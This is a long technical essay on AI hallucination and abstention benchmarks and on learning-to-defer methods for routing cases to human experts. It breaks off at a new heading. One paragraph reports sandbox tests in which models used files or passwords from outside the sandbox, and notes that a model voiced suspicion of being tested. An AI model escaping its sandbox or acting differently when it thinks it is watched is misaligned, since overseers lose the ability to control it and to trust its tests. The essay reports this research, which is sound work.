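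Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. The rest of this table can be calculated from the published figures for two leading models, and its values are rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

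Fable 5.1 gives more right answers and more than four times as many wrong ones. It scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a confidence target of roughly 0.35.

Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it answered 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88% on the rest, so it was wrong on about 41% of all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong on about 5% of a harder set.

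Newer releases do not always improve on both measures, and a model's benchmark score and hallucination rate can rise together. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when unsure. A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it declines most questions. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a model with only a billion parameters as the best on this measure, at 1%. A model that small probably gets few hard questions right and declines nearly all the others.

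Companies also publish their own figures. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, 2026). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford told Fortune (2026) that the model's technical documentation does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations, so the rate is hard to compare with other companies' rates. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

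Longer reasoning before the answer has mixed effects. *PhantomBench* (2026) cites AbstentionBench's finding that training models to reason makes them worse at declining unanswerable questions. This would happen if training rewards scored a wrong final answer the same as no answer. On HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, reasoning reduced hallucinations, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that web search helped more, cutting the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, from about 60% to 30%.

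### The cost of declining too often

A model over-abstains when it declines a question that it had a better than t chance of getting right. How much this matters depends on the target t, so withholding a right answer is not always a mistake. The 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues gives a way to measure how much it matters. Each model answered a question twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The models were not told of any penalty in this test. The error rates below follow from the published scores with and without a penalty of 1.

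| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.30 |

The check is worthwhile whenever the penalty for an error is larger than the figure in the last column, so a user who gives an error the same weight as a right answer should want it on all four models. On a leaderboard that counts only accuracy, all four would score lower with the check.

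When the question stated the penalty, the check improved scores at every penalty above zero. Scores also improved at zero, but there the researchers had replaced the check with a step that picked the better of the two answers, so that gain did not come from declining to answer.

### Agents that hand a task back

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. It can return control to the user when it is stuck or unsure, and this matters more than in question answering because errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being right and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole task has a 67% chance of being right. An agent with a target of 75% should not finish that task unattended, even though each step looks safe. It would do better to ask the user about the few steps it is least sure of.

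Most agent benchmarks give no credit to an agent for saying that it does not know. SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, checks whether the agent's code passes a set of tests, so an agent that stops to report an unclear requirement scores the same as one that submits broken code. On its version of a legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. This removes the reward for inventing something, but an agent that stops still gets no credit.

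Developers encourage users to settle doubts at the start of a task. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's advice to let Fable 5 interview users about what they want before it works overnight.

The available evidence on whether agents stop when they should is indirect. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so an agent that respected the limits would have to give up on those tasks. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. This is a large improvement, but the figures measure how often the models took forbidden shortcuts, not whether they told anyone that they were stuck. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often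 than earlier Claude models did, so it may behave differently in real use.

Older models often carried on without the material they needed. Hetzscholdt (2026) recounts in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that OpenAI's o3 still answered 86.7% of the time when testers asked about images they had deleted. A proper test of when agents hand tasks back would have to count both the tasks an agent should have returned but didn't and the times it interrupted the user unnecessarily.

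### Whether users would accept it

One objection is that people will stop using a model that often declines to answer. Kate Soule, who works on IBM's language models, says in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not very useful. Hetzscholdt adds that a refusal is visible and attracts complaints, while an invented answer looks like success. Both opinions are plausible, but neither is based on a study of users.

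User satisfaction ratings would favour a model that guesses over one that admits it does not know, because users notice a refusal at once but may never discover that an answer was wrong. A fairer study would compare how good people's final decisions are, and how long they take, when they use a cautious model and when they use a bold one. It would also have to use ordinary questions, since SimpleQA's obscure facts make any honest model look unhelpful.

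A model that is unsure can say so and still offer an answer. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score only when the model is more than 70% confident. A model that declines must also give its best guess and its confidence in that guess. The user then has to decide how far to trust the guess, which the radiologists and heart-sound participants described earlier found hard.

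## Learning to defer: handing a case to the one likelier to be right

The abstention rules described so far ignore who receives the cases a model declines. In deferral, the model hands a case to a particular person, called the expert, when that person is more likely to get it right. The expert answers without seeing the model's answer, so the model can't mislead them. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to prefer deferral over showing people a machine's second opinion, which they tend to follow even when it is wrong.

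### The deferral rule

Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is a special case of deferral. If the expert has the same average loss α on every case and the designer adds a fee γ for the expert's time, deferring is the same as rejecting at a fixed cost c = α + γ. The skin-lesion clinic's cost of 0.42 would therefore suit a doctor with no fee who was wrong on 42% of lesions of every type. Real experts are better at some cases than others, so the cost of deferring should vary by case.

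The best rule follows from comparing the two options on one case. As in Chow's rule, let p(x) be the probability of the likeliest class. Let a(x) be the probability that the expert answers case x correctly, and let c now be only the fee for asking. If the model answers, it does best to name the likeliest class, and it is wrong with probability 1 − p(x). If it defers, the average cost is 1 − a(x) + c. Deferring is cheaper when

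$$a(x)-c \;>\; p(x)$$

No other gate has a lower average loss, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss on every case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for the case where consulting the expert adds no penalty. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a more general loss, with one weight for the expert's mistakes and a separate penalty for each consultation. A clinic could use it if a doctor's mistake were more or less serious than a model's.

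The expert may have information that the model lacks, but a(x) can depend only on the model's input. In the clinic, the doctor may be certain about one type B lesion and unsure about the next, depending on the patient's history. The gate cannot distinguish these lesions, so it treats the doctor as 85% accurate on both.

With no fee, the gate defers type B, which the doctor diagnoses correctly 85% of the time and the model 60%. It keeps types A (doctor 90%, model 95%) and C (doctor 50%, model 55%). The clinic's accuracy is then 88.0%, the highest that any assignment by type can reach. If the doctor has time for only 10% of lesions, all of them should be type B. Each deferred lesion then adds 0.25 correct diagnoses on average, so accuracy rises from 80.5% to 83.0%, whereas rejection would send the doctor type C and lower accuracy to 80.0%. Deferring each further 10% of lesions adds 2.5 points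 until type B runs out at 30%.

A limit on the doctor's time has the same effect as a fee for each referral. At a fee of 0.25, the clinic is no better or worse off for deferring a type B lesion, so a clinic that limits deferrals to 10% of cases acts as if each referral were as bad as a quarter of a wrong diagnosis. If its managers think a referral is less bad than that, they should find the doctor more time.

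Madras and colleagues compared deferral with rejection on criminal records, used to predict reoffending, and on health insurance records. They simulated each expert with a second classifier that had an extra piece of information. In one test, they flipped 30% of the expert's answers for younger defendants or for male patients, which made the expert less accurate overall than the model. Compared with the rejecting models, the deferring models sent this expert more cases from the group where it was reliable and fewer from the other group. The best deferring model outperformed both the model alone and the expert alone.

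The extra information revealed a lot, however. For defendants, it was whether they later committed a violent offence, which shows the correct answer for everyone who did.

### Why the rule is hard to learn

Nobody knows p(x) or a(x) exactly, so the system has to learn from past cases labeled with both the right answer and the expert's answer. The goal is to find the classifier and gate that make the fewest errors on these cases, but gradient-based training can't minimize the error count directly because the count changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

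The difficulty remains even for very simple models. Mozannar and colleagues studied two-class problems in which both the classifier and the gate separate cases with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. When there is no expert, a computer can quickly find a line that separates the classes perfectly, if one exists. They proved that once an expert is added, no fast algorithm can guarantee a pair of lines that does noticeably better than guessing, even if some pair makes no errors. The result holds unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which few computer scientists believe.

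The proof uses an expert who always gives the same answer. Suppose that lesions are malignant if they lie on the correct side of both of two lines, and benign otherwise, and that the expert calls every lesion benign. A perfect system could use one line as the gate, deferring every lesion on its wrong side, and the other as the classifier for the rest. Any fast method of learning to defer would therefore also find two such lines from examples, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

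An exact search is still possible for problems of moderate size. Mozannar and colleagues wrote the task as an integer program with two yes-or-no variables for each training case, one for whether the gate defers it and one for whether the classifier gets it wrong. On one artificial dataset with 1,000 training cases, the exact search had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and a best possible rate of 7.5%. The search becomes slow on large datasets, so most systems use a surrogate loss instead.

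### Adding a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. A network for K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and the extra one, written ⊥, means "defer". The network gives each output a positive weight and divides by the total, an operation called softmax, to get shares q that add up to 1. The system takes the option with the largest share. If y is the right answer and m is the expert's, the loss for one case is

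$$L=-\log q_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}(x)$$

The first term is the usual training loss for a classifier, and it falls as the right class gets a larger share. The second term applies only when the expert was right, and it falls as "defer" gets a larger share.

To see what this loss teaches, consider its average over many cases that look the same to the model. Write η_k for the probability that class k is right. The average is

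$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log q_k\;-\;a\,\log q_{\perp}$$

The coefficients η_k add up to 1, and the expert's accuracy a brings the total to 1 + a. A sum of this form, with shares that must add up to 1, is smallest when each share is proportional to its coefficient:

$$q_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+a}\qquad\qquad q_{\perp}=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

Every share has the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when a is greater than the largest η_k, which is p(x). This is the deferral rule with no fee. The loss is therefore consistent: minimising it perfectly gives the best possible decisions. In the clinic, the shares would be:

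| Type | Likelier diagnosis | Other diagnosis | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | Model answers |
| B | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.459 | Doctor answers |
| C | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 | Model answers |

The loss that Madras and colleagues used to train their gate is not consistent. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on CIFAR-10, the gate learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images shrank towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so the classifier always seemed the better choice.

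Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, found a subtler failure in systems that also choose what information the expert receives. Suppose the penalty for sending a case to one doctor is 0.10 without a scan and 0.90 with it, while the penalty for a second doctor is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first doctor without the scan. A natural surrogate multiplies a smooth loss for the choice of doctor by another for the choice of scan. In one version, this gives each doctor a score of twice the square root of the product of their two penalties, which is 0.60 for the first doctor and 0.40 for the second. The system picks the second doctor because the first doctor's score includes the high penalty for a scan that the best choice leaves out.

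They also gave a bound for a standard surrogate loss like the one above, for systems that only choose among fixed experts. If training ends with this loss u above its lowest possible value, the average cost of the decisions is at most 2√(Cu) above the best possible, where C is the largest cost a case can have. With C = 1, the bound guarantees an error rate within one percentage point of the best only if u is at most 0.000025. Training rarely gets that close, so the bound mainly shows that driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the average cost to its minimum.

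### Estimates above 100%

The "defer" share also contains an estimate of how often the expert is right. Solving the equation for q_⊥ gives

$$a=\frac{q_{\perp}}{1-q_{\perp}}$$

For type B, this is 0.459/0.541, or 85%, as it should be. But Verma and Nalisnick (2022) pointed out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* that nothing keeps q_⊥ below one half. If a trained network gave "defer" a share of 0.60 on type B lesions, the doctor's implied accuracy would be 150%.

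The correct share for "defer" is never more than one half, even when the expert is always right and the model knows nothing. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they often give it more. In a simulation on CIFAR-10 with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest, the estimate of the expert's chance of being right was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images.

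The decision to defer can still be correct when this happens, but the clinic couldn't use the number for anything else, such as telling a patient how reliable the doctor's diagnosis is or comparing the doctor's advantage with a fee. Rounding the impossible values down to 100% helps little, because the true values are usually much lower.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the single choice among K + 1 options with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: is it class 1, is it class 2, and so on, and is the expert right? Each has its own score s and its own loss, φ(s) = log(1 + e^(−s)), which is small when s is large. The total is

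$$\varphi(s_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\varphi(-s_k)+\begin{cases}\varphi(s_{\perp}) & \text{if the expert was right}\\ \varphi(-s_{\perp}) & \text{if the expert was wrong}\end{cases}$$

The expert's estimated accuracy is then 1/(1 + e^(−s_⊥)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This one-versus-all loss is also consistent. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, it cut the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy from 7.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Another test used about 10,000 images of skin lesions. The expert was a second network that also received details about the patient and was right 74% of the time. The one-versus-all estimates of the expert's error rate were again much closer to the truth than those from the earlier loss, and the system was at least as accurate.

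The drawback is that the probabilities a one-versus-all model gives for separate questions need not sum to 100%. It can give a lesion a 70% probability of being malignant and a 60% probability of being benign.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced the fault to the symmetry of the original loss, which treats "defer" as a class like any other. The class probabilities must add up to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate number. They proved that any symmetric loss of this kind leads to the same impossible estimates. Their repair keeps softmax for the classes and computes the expert's accuracy differently. Let w_top be the weight of the likeliest class, R the total weight of the other classes, and w_⊥ the weight of "defer". Then

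$$p=\frac{w_{\text{top}}}{w_{\text{top}}+R}\qquad\qquad a=\frac{w_{\perp}}{w_{\perp}+R}$$

Both numbers stay between 0 and 1. They also have the same form, so a > p exactly when w_⊥ > w_top. The system can therefore still choose the option with the largest weight.

Cao and colleagues compared the three losses on tasks that included the three below: classifying photographs from CIFAR-100, finding offensive posts and recognising distorted photographs. For CIFAR-100, the simulated expert was 75% accurate on 60 of the 100 classes and guessed on the rest. The last column is the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

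| Task | Loss | System wrong | Coverage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | "Defer" class | 24.1% | 60% | 18.7 |
| | One-versus-all | 22.8% | 80% | 6.1 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 93% | 5.6 |
| Offensive posts | "Defer" class | 8.7% | 70% | 4.0 |
| | One-versus-all | 9.6% | 77% | 1.7 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 8.1% | 82% | 1.5 |
| Distorted photographs | "Defer" class | 15.1% | 26% | 22.9 |
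| | One-versus-all | 14.2% | 22% | 11.6 |
| | Asymmetric softmax | 12.6% | 39% | 8.1 |

The error rates differ by only a few points, but the expert's workload differs greatly. On CIFAR-100, the system with a "defer" class sent the expert 40% of the photographs, while the one with the asymmetric softmax sent 7%.

A system that has learned to rely on its expert may also do badly when the expert is busy. In another CIFAR-100 test, the expert was 94% accurate on 60 classes. With no limit on deferral, the "defer" class and the asymmetric softmax had similar error rates, 18.7% and 19.3%. When the expert could take only 10% of the photographs, the error rate rose to 59.4% with the "defer" class and 22.9% with the asymmetric softmax. The classifier trained with the "defer" class had learned little about the photographs it would otherwise have handed over.

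### Training the model and the gate together or in turn

Raghu and colleagues (2019) had proposed a simpler method, known as staged training. It trains the classifier for accuracy as if there were no expert, trains a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defers whenever the expert's estimated chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Joint training fits the classifier and the gate, which decides when to defer, at the same time. Okati and colleagues (2021) alternated between training the classifier on cases where it did better than the expert and refitting the gate.

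If the classifier can represent any pattern and has unlimited data, staged training works as well as joint training. The deferral rule compares a(x) with p(x), and the best classifier predicts the most likely class whether or not an expert is available. Joint training can help only if the classifier is too simple, or has too little data, to do well on every case. It must then trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others, and it should give up accuracy where the expert can make up for it.

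The clinic's hypothetical models from the discussion of training for the team's payoff show how staged and joint training differ. The model that is better on type B is 85.0% accurate alone, and the one that is better on type A but worse elsewhere is 78.8% accurate. Staged training picks the first because it is more accurate alone, and with the best gate the clinic reaches 88.0% accuracy. Joint training picks the second. Its extra mistakes are on type B, where the doctor answers, and on type C, and the clinic reaches 89.3%.

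Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, studied how much extra error staged training can cause when there are two classes. Their bounds depend on the classifier's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that models of its kind can label in every possible way. For any kind of classifier and gate, some combination of data and expert makes the error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher after staged training than after joint training. A linear classifier with 20 features has a d of 21, so its worst-case extra error is at least 4.5 percentage points. For a large neural network, this lower limit is close to zero. They also proved that, with suitably chosen kinds of model, the extra error need not exceed the gate's VC dimension divided by the classifier's.

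Staged training has an advantage when data are limited. Joint training needs the expert's answer on every training case, but staged training needs it only for fitting the gate, so the classifier can also learn from cases that have a known diagnosis but no expert answer. Charusaie and colleagues showed that this can give staged training the better guarantee if the best possible classifier is among those it can learn.

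Tests on images have mostly favoured joint training. Mozannar and Sontag trained a joint system and a staged system on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with the expert's answer. The joint system was 70.1% accurate and the staged one 62.3%, partly because staged training had to fit two networks to the same small dataset. In a test with answers from real people, who were right about 95.2% of the time, the joint system scored 96.3% and the staged one 95.1%, so only the joint system was more accurate than the people alone. However, it sent them 48% of the images, compared with about 21% for the staged system. In a test on offensive posts with a simulated expert, the two systems' accuracy differed by half a percentage point or less.

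The same experiment on posts showed that a combined system can treat people less equally than either of its parts. It measured the gap between how often posts in African-American English and other posts were wrongly flagged. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both kinds of post, and 0.449 for the staged system that combined them. With an expert who made more mistakes on the other posts, the combined gap fell to 0.151. Joint training did not reduce the gap much, so a designer has to measure it for the whole system.

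### Consistency when the model is limited

Like the early results on rejection, the consistency results above assume that training can choose any function. Mozannar and Sontag tested a case where this assumption fails because the classifier and gate were both linear. The data contained two groups, and the expert was good at one of them. The best plan was to fit the classifier to the other group.

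For this test, they multiplied the classifier's term in the loss by a number α on cases where the expert was right. With α = 0, the classifier ignored those cases, and the system was on average 6.4 points more accurate than a staged one over 200 trials. With α = 1, the value for which they had proved consistency, the system was no more accurate than the staged one, because the classifier was still being trained to fit both groups.

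Mozannar and colleagues therefore asked for a different guarantee. A loss is realizable-consistent if, whenever some classifier and gate of the chosen kind make no errors, minimising the loss finds a pair that makes no errors. Mao notes that neither the "defer" class loss nor the one-versus-all loss has this property. The reason is visible in the "defer" class loss. When the expert is right, the loss for that case is −log q_y − log q_⊥. The two shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the loss is lowest when each is one half, and it never falls below 2 log 2, or about 1.39. The classifier gets a penalty for not learning a case that it could safely have left to the expert. Their replacement is

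$$-2\log\big(q_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,q_{\perp}(x)\big)$$

When the expert is right, this loss is zero if the shares given to the right class and to deferring add up to 1, however they are divided. The model can therefore learn the case or leave it to the expert without penalty. When the expert is wrong, only the share given to the right class lowers the loss.

On artificial data that a pair of linear models could fit perfectly, only this loss and the exact search came close to zero error. On CIFAR-10 with simulated experts, it beat the next-best method by 0.8 points on average. On each real dataset, it did about as well as the best competing method. For the real datasets, the researchers used a version with an extra term that trains the classifier on every case, which makes better use of limited data but gives up the guarantee.

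The replacement loss has two other weaknesses. It can have several low points, so training may settle in one that is not the lowest. Mozannar and colleagues also could not show that it is consistent in the original sense, and they left open whether any loss could be consistent in both senses. A year later, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* introduced losses that are.

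### Estimating classes and experts separately

A deferral system may have several experts to choose from, some of them other models. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) showed that with several experts, the earlier losses can train badly even if they are consistent. These losses have one "defer" class for each expert, and every expert who is right about a case adds another term to the loss. If six of eight experts are right, the case counts seven times as much in training as it would in ordinary classification. Training therefore concentrates on cases that most experts get right, which tend to be easy, and neglects the close calls, where the choice between the model and an expert matters most.

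Their alternative removes the competition between classes and experts. One part of the network estimates the class probabilities p_k with a softmax, and another estimates each expert's accuracy u_j with a separate yes-or-no question. For J experts, with answers m_1 to m_J, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big(\mathbb{1}[m_j=y]\log u_j(x)+\mathbb{1}[m_j\neq y]\log\big(1-u_j(x)\big)\Big)$$

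λ sets how much the experts' part counts. The gate compares the highest class probability with the highest expert accuracy and picks the higher. Adding an expert doesn't change what the classifier learns from a case. Every expert who is right gets credit.

In a test on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped, a classifier working alone scored about 91%. The new system scored about 92% with 8, 16 or 32 experts. The system trained with the asymmetric softmax did worse than the classifier alone, and its accuracy fell from 86.0% with 8 experts to 78.3% with 32. On images labeled by real people, the accuracy of the classifier trained with the asymmetric softmax fell from 89% with 5 annotators to 47% with 20. The new system's classifier stayed at about 89%, and the full system was more accurate than any other at every number of annotators.

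This solution also weakens the case for joint training. The classifier's part of the loss does not depend on the experts, so a classifier that shares no layers with the experts' part learns the same thing it would in staged training. In the test with two groups and linear models, it would make the same mistake as a staged classifier and try to fit both groups. The new loss therefore suits large networks, which have little to gain from specialising, better than small or interpretable models, which can still gain from adapting to their expert.

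The gains from deferral were also modest. In a forest cover classification task with five other models as the experts, always choosing the right expert would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points. The new system scored 93.4%, half a point more than a classifier trained alone, but its own classifier scored 94.1%. If that figure covers all the test cases, as the paper's other results suggest, the system would have done slightly better by never deferring.

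## What deferral assumes about people, and how it works in practice

Most of the deferral methods described so far need the expert's answer on every training case, put no limit on the expert's time, and assume that the same person will be on duty once the system is in use. Researchers have relaxed these assumptions one by one, mostly in simulations. They have paid less attention to whether people decide deferred cases the same way they decide others. Large screening programmes have so far used simpler arrangements than the theory describes.

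### Several experts

With several experts, the deferral rule gives each case to whichever of the model and the experts is most likely to get it right. Suppose the skin-lesion clinic hires a second doctor, who is right on 80% of type A lesions, 75% of type B and 80% of type C. The model keeps type A, the first doctor takes type B and the new doctor takes type C. The clinic's accuracy rises from 88.0% to 90.5%, even though the new doctor is less accurate overall (78.5%) than either the model or the first doctor.

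The system can also ask several experts and let them vote. This makes sense when an extra opinion costs little, but it helps only if the system picks the voters well. If three doctors are each right on 85% of type B lesions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 93.9% of the time. If one doctor is right 85% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 76.8% of the time, and the clinic would do better to ask the first doctor alone.

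Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, pick them case by case with conformal inference, a method that uses past cases to build sets with a guaranteed chance of containing the right item. The items are usually possible diagnoses. Here they are experts, and the group should include the best one at least 90% of the time. The simplest version works as follows:

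1. For each case in a sample with known answers, rank the experts by their estimated chance of being right.
2. Add up these estimates from the top of the ranking until every expert who was in fact right is included, and record the total.
3. Find the total that is large enough for 90% of the sample.
4. For a new case, add experts from the top until their estimates reach that total, then take a majority vote.

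This version chooses groups that are too large, because weak experts are sometimes right by luck and step 2 then has to go far down the ranking to include them. A second version penalises experts whose estimated accuracy falls below a cut-off, and its groups were close to the right size in tests on CIFAR-10 with ten simulated experts. When only one or two of the ten had mastered the kind of photograph being classified, these groups were right about 90% of the time, compared with less than 80% for a vote among the five top-ranked experts. When three or more had mastered it, the two methods did equally well, because three experts are a majority of five.

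The guarantee about including the best expert does not ensure that the vote is right. Real doctors who trained together may also make the same mistakes, so a vote among them could be less useful than one among simulated experts.

The choice of group also depends on good estimates of each expert's accuracy. If the network has one "defer" class per expert, an error in one expert's estimate spreads to the others. In a simulation by Verma and colleagues, the estimate for an expert who guessed at random generally got worse as three other experts became more skilled. The one-versus-all loss, which treats each expert as a separate prediction problem, did not have this problem.

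A system can choose what an expert sees as well as which expert to ask. Montreuil and colleagues showed that giving an expert extra information is worthwhile when it reduces their expected error by more than its fee. Suppose a close-up image has a fee of 0.10 and raises the first doctor's accuracy on type C lesions from 50% to 75%. Subtracting the fee leaves the doctor at 65%, compared with 55% for the model. A clinic without the second doctor should then send type C lesions to the first doctor if the image is available, and otherwise leave them to the model.

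### A few answers from each expert

A clinic with ten doctors and 2,000 training photographs would need 20,000 diagnoses to train a basic deferral system, one from each doctor for each photograph. Mozannar and Sontag suggested collecting fewer diagnoses and training a small model on the cases each expert has answered to predict when that expert will be wrong. The model's predictions fill in for the missing answers.

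*Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions* (Hemmer, Thede and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea in three steps. First, a network learns to recognise the classes from the correct answers, which are available for every case. Second, a very simple model uses that network's description of each image to predict whether the expert will be right. It learns from the few cases the expert has answered. On the rest, when it is confident about an image, it is trained to make the same prediction for a heavily altered copy. Third, the method fills in the expert's missing answers, entering the correct answer where the model predicts the expert would be right and a random wrong one elsewhere. Any deferral method can then train on the completed record.

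A test of the method used 2,350 chest X-rays that a radiologist had checked for cloudy patches in the lungs. With 12 of the radiologist's answers, six for each class, three earlier deferral methods were about 99% as accurate as they were with the radiologist's answers for every training image. All three did better than either the radiologist or the classifier alone.

A figure of 99% is less impressive than it sounds, because either party alone already comes close to the best result. The clinic's doctor scores 84.5%, which is 96% of the 88.0% that deferral can reach. A system that reached 99% of 88.0% would score 87.1% and lose about a quarter of deferral's gain over the doctor. Twelve answers from the clinic's doctor would also include only about two mistakes, too few to show which lesions the doctor finds difficult.

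With the filled-in answers, the differences in accuracy between age groups also grew under all three deferral methods, by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points on average. The gap between men and women narrowed under two of the three. The researchers concluded that the method does not systematically widen such gaps, but the consistent result for age is still a reason to check for them.

Charusaie and colleagues also reduce the number of answers needed, by choosing which cases to ask about. Suppose the doctor is always right about lesions below some darkness level and always wrong above it. If the clinic always asks about a lesion in the middle of the remaining range, each answer rules out half the possible levels. It can then locate the level to within 1% of the scale with seven questions, compared with roughly a hundred if it chose lesions at random.

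Their algorithm applies this idea to more complicated patterns. It starts with a set of possible descriptions of where the expert errs, requests answers for cases where those descriptions differ, and discards every description that is inconsistent with the answers. It then uses the remaining description to fill in the answers it did not request. In theory, halving the final error rate takes about four times as many answers when the cases are random, but only a roughly fixed number of extra answers when the algorithm chooses them.

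The saving depends on the strong assumption that one of the descriptions predicts the expert's mistakes perfectly from the photograph alone. This assumption fails for the clinic's doctor, because some of the doctor's type B diagnoses depend on the patient's history. The researchers tested the algorithm on artificial data for which the assumption held. They expected that the theory could be extended to cases where the assumption does not hold, but had not yet done so.

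### A limited working day

An earlier calculation showed that a limit on the doctor's time acts like a fee for each referral. A fee chosen during training works only as long as staffing stays the same, and real teams have holidays, part-time staff and busy days. Deciding cases one at a time can also waste the best people. Suppose two lesions arrive and two doctors each have time for one:

| | First doctor right | Second doctor right | Model right |
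|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Lesion 2 | 90% | 55% | 50% |

A system that handles the lesions in order sends lesion 1 to the first doctor, who can then take no more cases, and lesion 2 to the second. The expected number of correct answers is 0.95 + 0.55 = 1.50. The opposite assignment gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, therefore assign a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work, at once. Their system, DeCCaF, has a classifier and a second model that estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. Let P(i, a) be the estimated chance that case i gets a right answer from option a, which is either an automatic answer or a particular expert. Let A(i, a) be 1 if the system picks that option and 0 if not. It then solves

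$$\max_A \sum_i\sum_a P(i,a)\,A(i,a)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_a A(i,a)=1 \;\text{ for every case},\qquad \sum_i A(i,j)\le H_j \;\text{ for every expert } j$$

H_j is the number of cases expert j can take that day. Because it is used only at this stage, the clinic can change it every morning without retraining anything. Finding the best assignment for a large batch can take a very long time, but in the researchers' tests the solver's answers barely improved after a minute.

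DeCCaF needs only one expert's answer per training case, which is what most workplaces have on file. It learns from the whole team's answers together, with the expert's identity as an input, so what it learns about one person can inform its estimates for the others. It gives more weight in training to cases where mistakes are more serious.

Alves and colleagues, most of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of a million artificial bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. One model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these alerts about equally among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. The table shows the average weighted number of mistakes per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected honest applicant as 0.057. The two columns show results when the flagging model wrongly flags 5% and 15%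 of honest applications.

| Who handles the alerts | 5% wrongly flagged | 15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every flagged application is rejected | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Classifier and analysts, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Earlier multi-expert method, one case at a time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six combinations of alert rate and cost, the average saving was 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the earlier method in five of the six. In the sixth, where a missed fraud cost as much as about 88 false alarms, it did no better than random assignment. The models of the analysts could not reliably predict which decisions would be correct when the costs were this uneven. The test is more informative about dividing work among people than about automation, because the classifier could take only about a tenth of the alerts.

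### Experts the system has never seen

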